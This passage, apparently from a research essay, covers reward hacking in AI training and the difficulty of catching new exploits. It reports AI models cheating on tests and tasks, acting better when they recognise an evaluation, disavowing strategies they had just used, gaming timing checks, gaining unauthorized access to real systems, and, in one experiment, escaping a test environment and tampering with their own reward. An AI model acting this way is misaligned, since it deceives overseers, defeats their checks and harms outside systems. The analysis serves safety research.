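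Later tests show no steady trend. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits, such as a file with the solution, in 21 text games so that a program could detect their use with certainty. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, compared two Anthropic models on a task designed to tempt them to take a shortcut, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

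| Test | Exploit rate, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| Chess against a stronger engine | o1-preview 36%, o3 88% |
| Planted exploits in text games (Roth and colleagues) | o3 16%, GPT-5-Codex 23%, GPT-5.4 8.5% |
| Tempting task, no mention of a test (peralice) | Fable 5.1 57%, Fable 5.2 34% |
| Same task, described as a benchmark (peralice) | Fable 5.1 53%, Fable 5.2 7% |

The averages for the text games don't show changes in the type of exploit. In two-player games, o3 never read a leaked file containing its opponent's instructions, GPT-5-Codex did so in 26.5% of trials, and GPT-5.4 did so in 2.9%. Each figure comes from at most 40 trials, so a measured 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Even so, this exploit went from rare to common in one generation and nearly disappeared in a later one.

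Roth and colleagues also found that most models exploited more as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. This helps reconcile the chess results with SpecBench. A stronger model has less need for an exploit on a task it can now solve, but this no longer applies if its developers move on to tasks it can't solve.

The last two rows of the table make any decline harder to interpret. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut about a fifth as often when the prompt mentioned a benchmark, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed. If a model recognizes a test without being told, its measured rate will understate how often it takes the shortcut elsewhere. peralice ran this experiment over a couple of days and describes the findings as tentative.

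*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, reports obvious cheating by several developers' models. When asked, the models disavowed the strategies they had just used. METR later recorded its highest cheating rate yet for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The cheating made the jump in capability hard to measure. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted the cheating.

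OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned actions such as getting around controls. In December 2026, the safety firm Gray Swan measured exploit rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). A gap this large between models available at the same time suggests that training matters at least as much as general capability.

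Reasoning training is one likely cause of these jumps. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such training substantially raises the exploit rate. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark in which reinforcement learning raised the rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

Tracking the rates of known exploits also misses new ones. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes two exploits that no earlier model had shown, so labels on earlier models' outputs would not have covered them. In one, the model was supposed to speed up training code, but it moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section and left only a quick lookup inside.

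All of these tests measure finished models on fixed tasks. None measures how often a new model exploits its predecessor's proxy at the first step of training, which is what people running a refit loop most need to know.

### Sharp thresholds and the choice of metric

Some apparent thresholds result from how researchers score models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about abilities in general in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Larger models seemed to gain arithmetic ability suddenly when only exactly correct answers counted, but the same models improved smoothly when nearly correct answers received partial credit. They also found that over 92% of the sudden abilities reported on a large benchmark appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

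The same thing can happen with an exploit that takes several steps. If it needs 20 steps, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, the whole exploit works with probability p²⁰. That probability is 1% when *p* is 80%, 12% at 90%, 36% at 95% and 67% at 98%. A team that counted only completed exploits would see a jump, but a team that measured individual steps could predict it.

Jason Wei, who had helped to popularize the idea of emergent abilities, replied that people often care about exact answers. His point applies more strongly to exploits than to arithmetic. An exploit that fails at step 19 usually earns no reward, so both the training signal and the damage come mainly from completed exploits. A smooth measure can improve forecasts of the shift in outputs, but it doesn't make the shift smaller.

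Du, Zeng and colleagues added an empirical objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). On some tasks, models performed at chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even under continuous metrics.

Scoring also probably doesn't explain the falls in true reward that Pan and colleagues found, because their true reward isn't all-or-nothing and the policies visibly behaved differently. A switch between strategies would explain them better. The proxy scores for merging and for stopping may each change smoothly with model size, but the policy adopts whichever strategy scores higher, so its behavior changes abruptly when the two scores cross. Anticipating the change would then require tracking the difference between the scores, which is possible only for someone who already knows that stopping the car is an option.

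### Dividing the jump

A team might try to recreate the missing intermediate behavior, so that people can label it before the new model trains.

#### Intermediate sizes

Suppose that an exploit's share is 2% in the old model and 60% in a new one with ten times the training compute, and that its log-odds rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. Keeping every shift below 10 percentage points would require at least five models in between, and a team could manage with five only if it already knew the curve and spaced the models accordingly. If the models' training compute were spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, the team would need ten. Training those ten from scratch would take about 3.8 times as much compute as training the new model.

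A single model halfway between the two, on the same logarithmic scale, would be much cheaper, at about 32% of the new model's cost. It would use the exploit in 15% of outputs, so 300 audits would produce about 45 examples for the next refit. The remaining shift would still be large, but the proxy would already have been refitted on examples of the exploit.

An intermediate model helps only if it shows the exploit. If behavior changes abruptly at a size between the intermediate and new models, the intermediate model will look as safe as the old one. Intermediate sizes also can't reveal a change caused by reasoning training rather than scale.

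#### Early checkpoints

Checkpoints of the new model take no extra work to produce, and they capture changes that come from training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of exploitation. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic changed the training tasks and resumed from a checkpoint from before the behavior began.

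Early checkpoints can make the proxy look better than it is. Pan and colleagues found that the proxy agreed with the true reward more closely in the first 1% of training than later. An exploit that depends on skills the model hasn't yet learned also can't be seen at an early checkpoint. And if the exploit is already common at the first checkpoint, the run has no earlier checkpoint to return to.

#### Staged access

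Developers can let a small group use a new model first and widen access as audits find no problems. The jump is as large as before, but this limits how many people it affects and gives developers labels from the new model.

The first stage has its own risks. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during external cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. Early users may also make different requests from later users, and a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being evaluated.

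The difference between a new model's actions and those of a trusted older one is a poor guide to whether the new model is exploiting the proxy, because a better policy also behaves differently. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors based on this comparison in five cases, using a smaller policy as the trusted one. The chance that a detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one ranged from 45% to 89%, where 50% is guessing, and every detector fell below 60% in at least one case.

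#### Forecasts from small models

Deng and colleagues' simulator, fitted to runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted exploit onsets in a 4-billion-parameter model. But the larger model trained on problems from the same pool and with loopholes that the researchers already knew. The forecast also needed a sample of the larger model's outputs to set the starting shares, so the researchers couldn't make it until that model existed.

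An exploit that the small model can't perform doesn't appear in its runs. Pan and colleagues similarly concluded from the sharp transitions they observed that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety.

### When loopholes outpace fixes

The Anthropic statement of August 2026 mentioned earlier is the clearest report of a developer falling behind. Starting with Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to use exploits was detected only late in training, Anthropic built tools to monitor for such behavior. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every training environment (a task together with its scoring), but a person still had to judge each environment the review flagged. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them, and exploits and configuration errors "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them."

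In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from exploits to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. Some flaws still got through, in part because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic's account attributes this more to the number of new environments and the shortage of people to judge them than to the explanation sometimes given, that models have become too capable to correct. Corrections had come to take longer than the time between new loopholes. The freeze stopped new loopholes from appearing until corrections caught up, and a developer can do this whenever it is willing to lose the time.

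Anthropic also tested what could happen without such repairs by training a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's production models did not go that far. Missing a jump can therefore lead to harmful behavior well beyond the tasks with the faulty proxy.

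### When iteration fails

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) makes the general sceptical case. He argues that if people can see a problem with an AI system and try again, they will probably fix it, so catastrophe is most likely where this loop breaks down, and safety research should concentrate on those cases. A sudden jump in capability could break the loop because the first system after the jump would have to be right on the first attempt. The loop could also break if a system behaves well in order to deceive its developers, or if nobody knows to look for a problem. Training on human approval can make matters worse, because it rewards hiding problems as well as solving them.

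Paul Christiano gives the best reply in an essay from the same year, which answers a similar argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano accepts that people may have to get the first critical attempt right, but argues that they can learn from earlier failures. Applied to proxies, this means people can learn what to audit for from a weaker model's exploits, even if the stronger model's exploits differ in detail.

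The reply holds up well for training runs. The odd notes to a reviewer appeared early enough for Anthropic to discard them along with three days of work, and a new model that exploits its proxy from the first step is easy to catch if anyone checks. The reply is weaker when checking fails. Nobody noticed Sonnet 3.7's habits until late in training, reviewers overruled accurate alarms, and Fable 5.2 behaved far better when told that it was in a test. The reply is weakest when the first bad interval does irreversible harm, such as a break-in at another company, because returning to an earlier checkpoint doesn't undo it.
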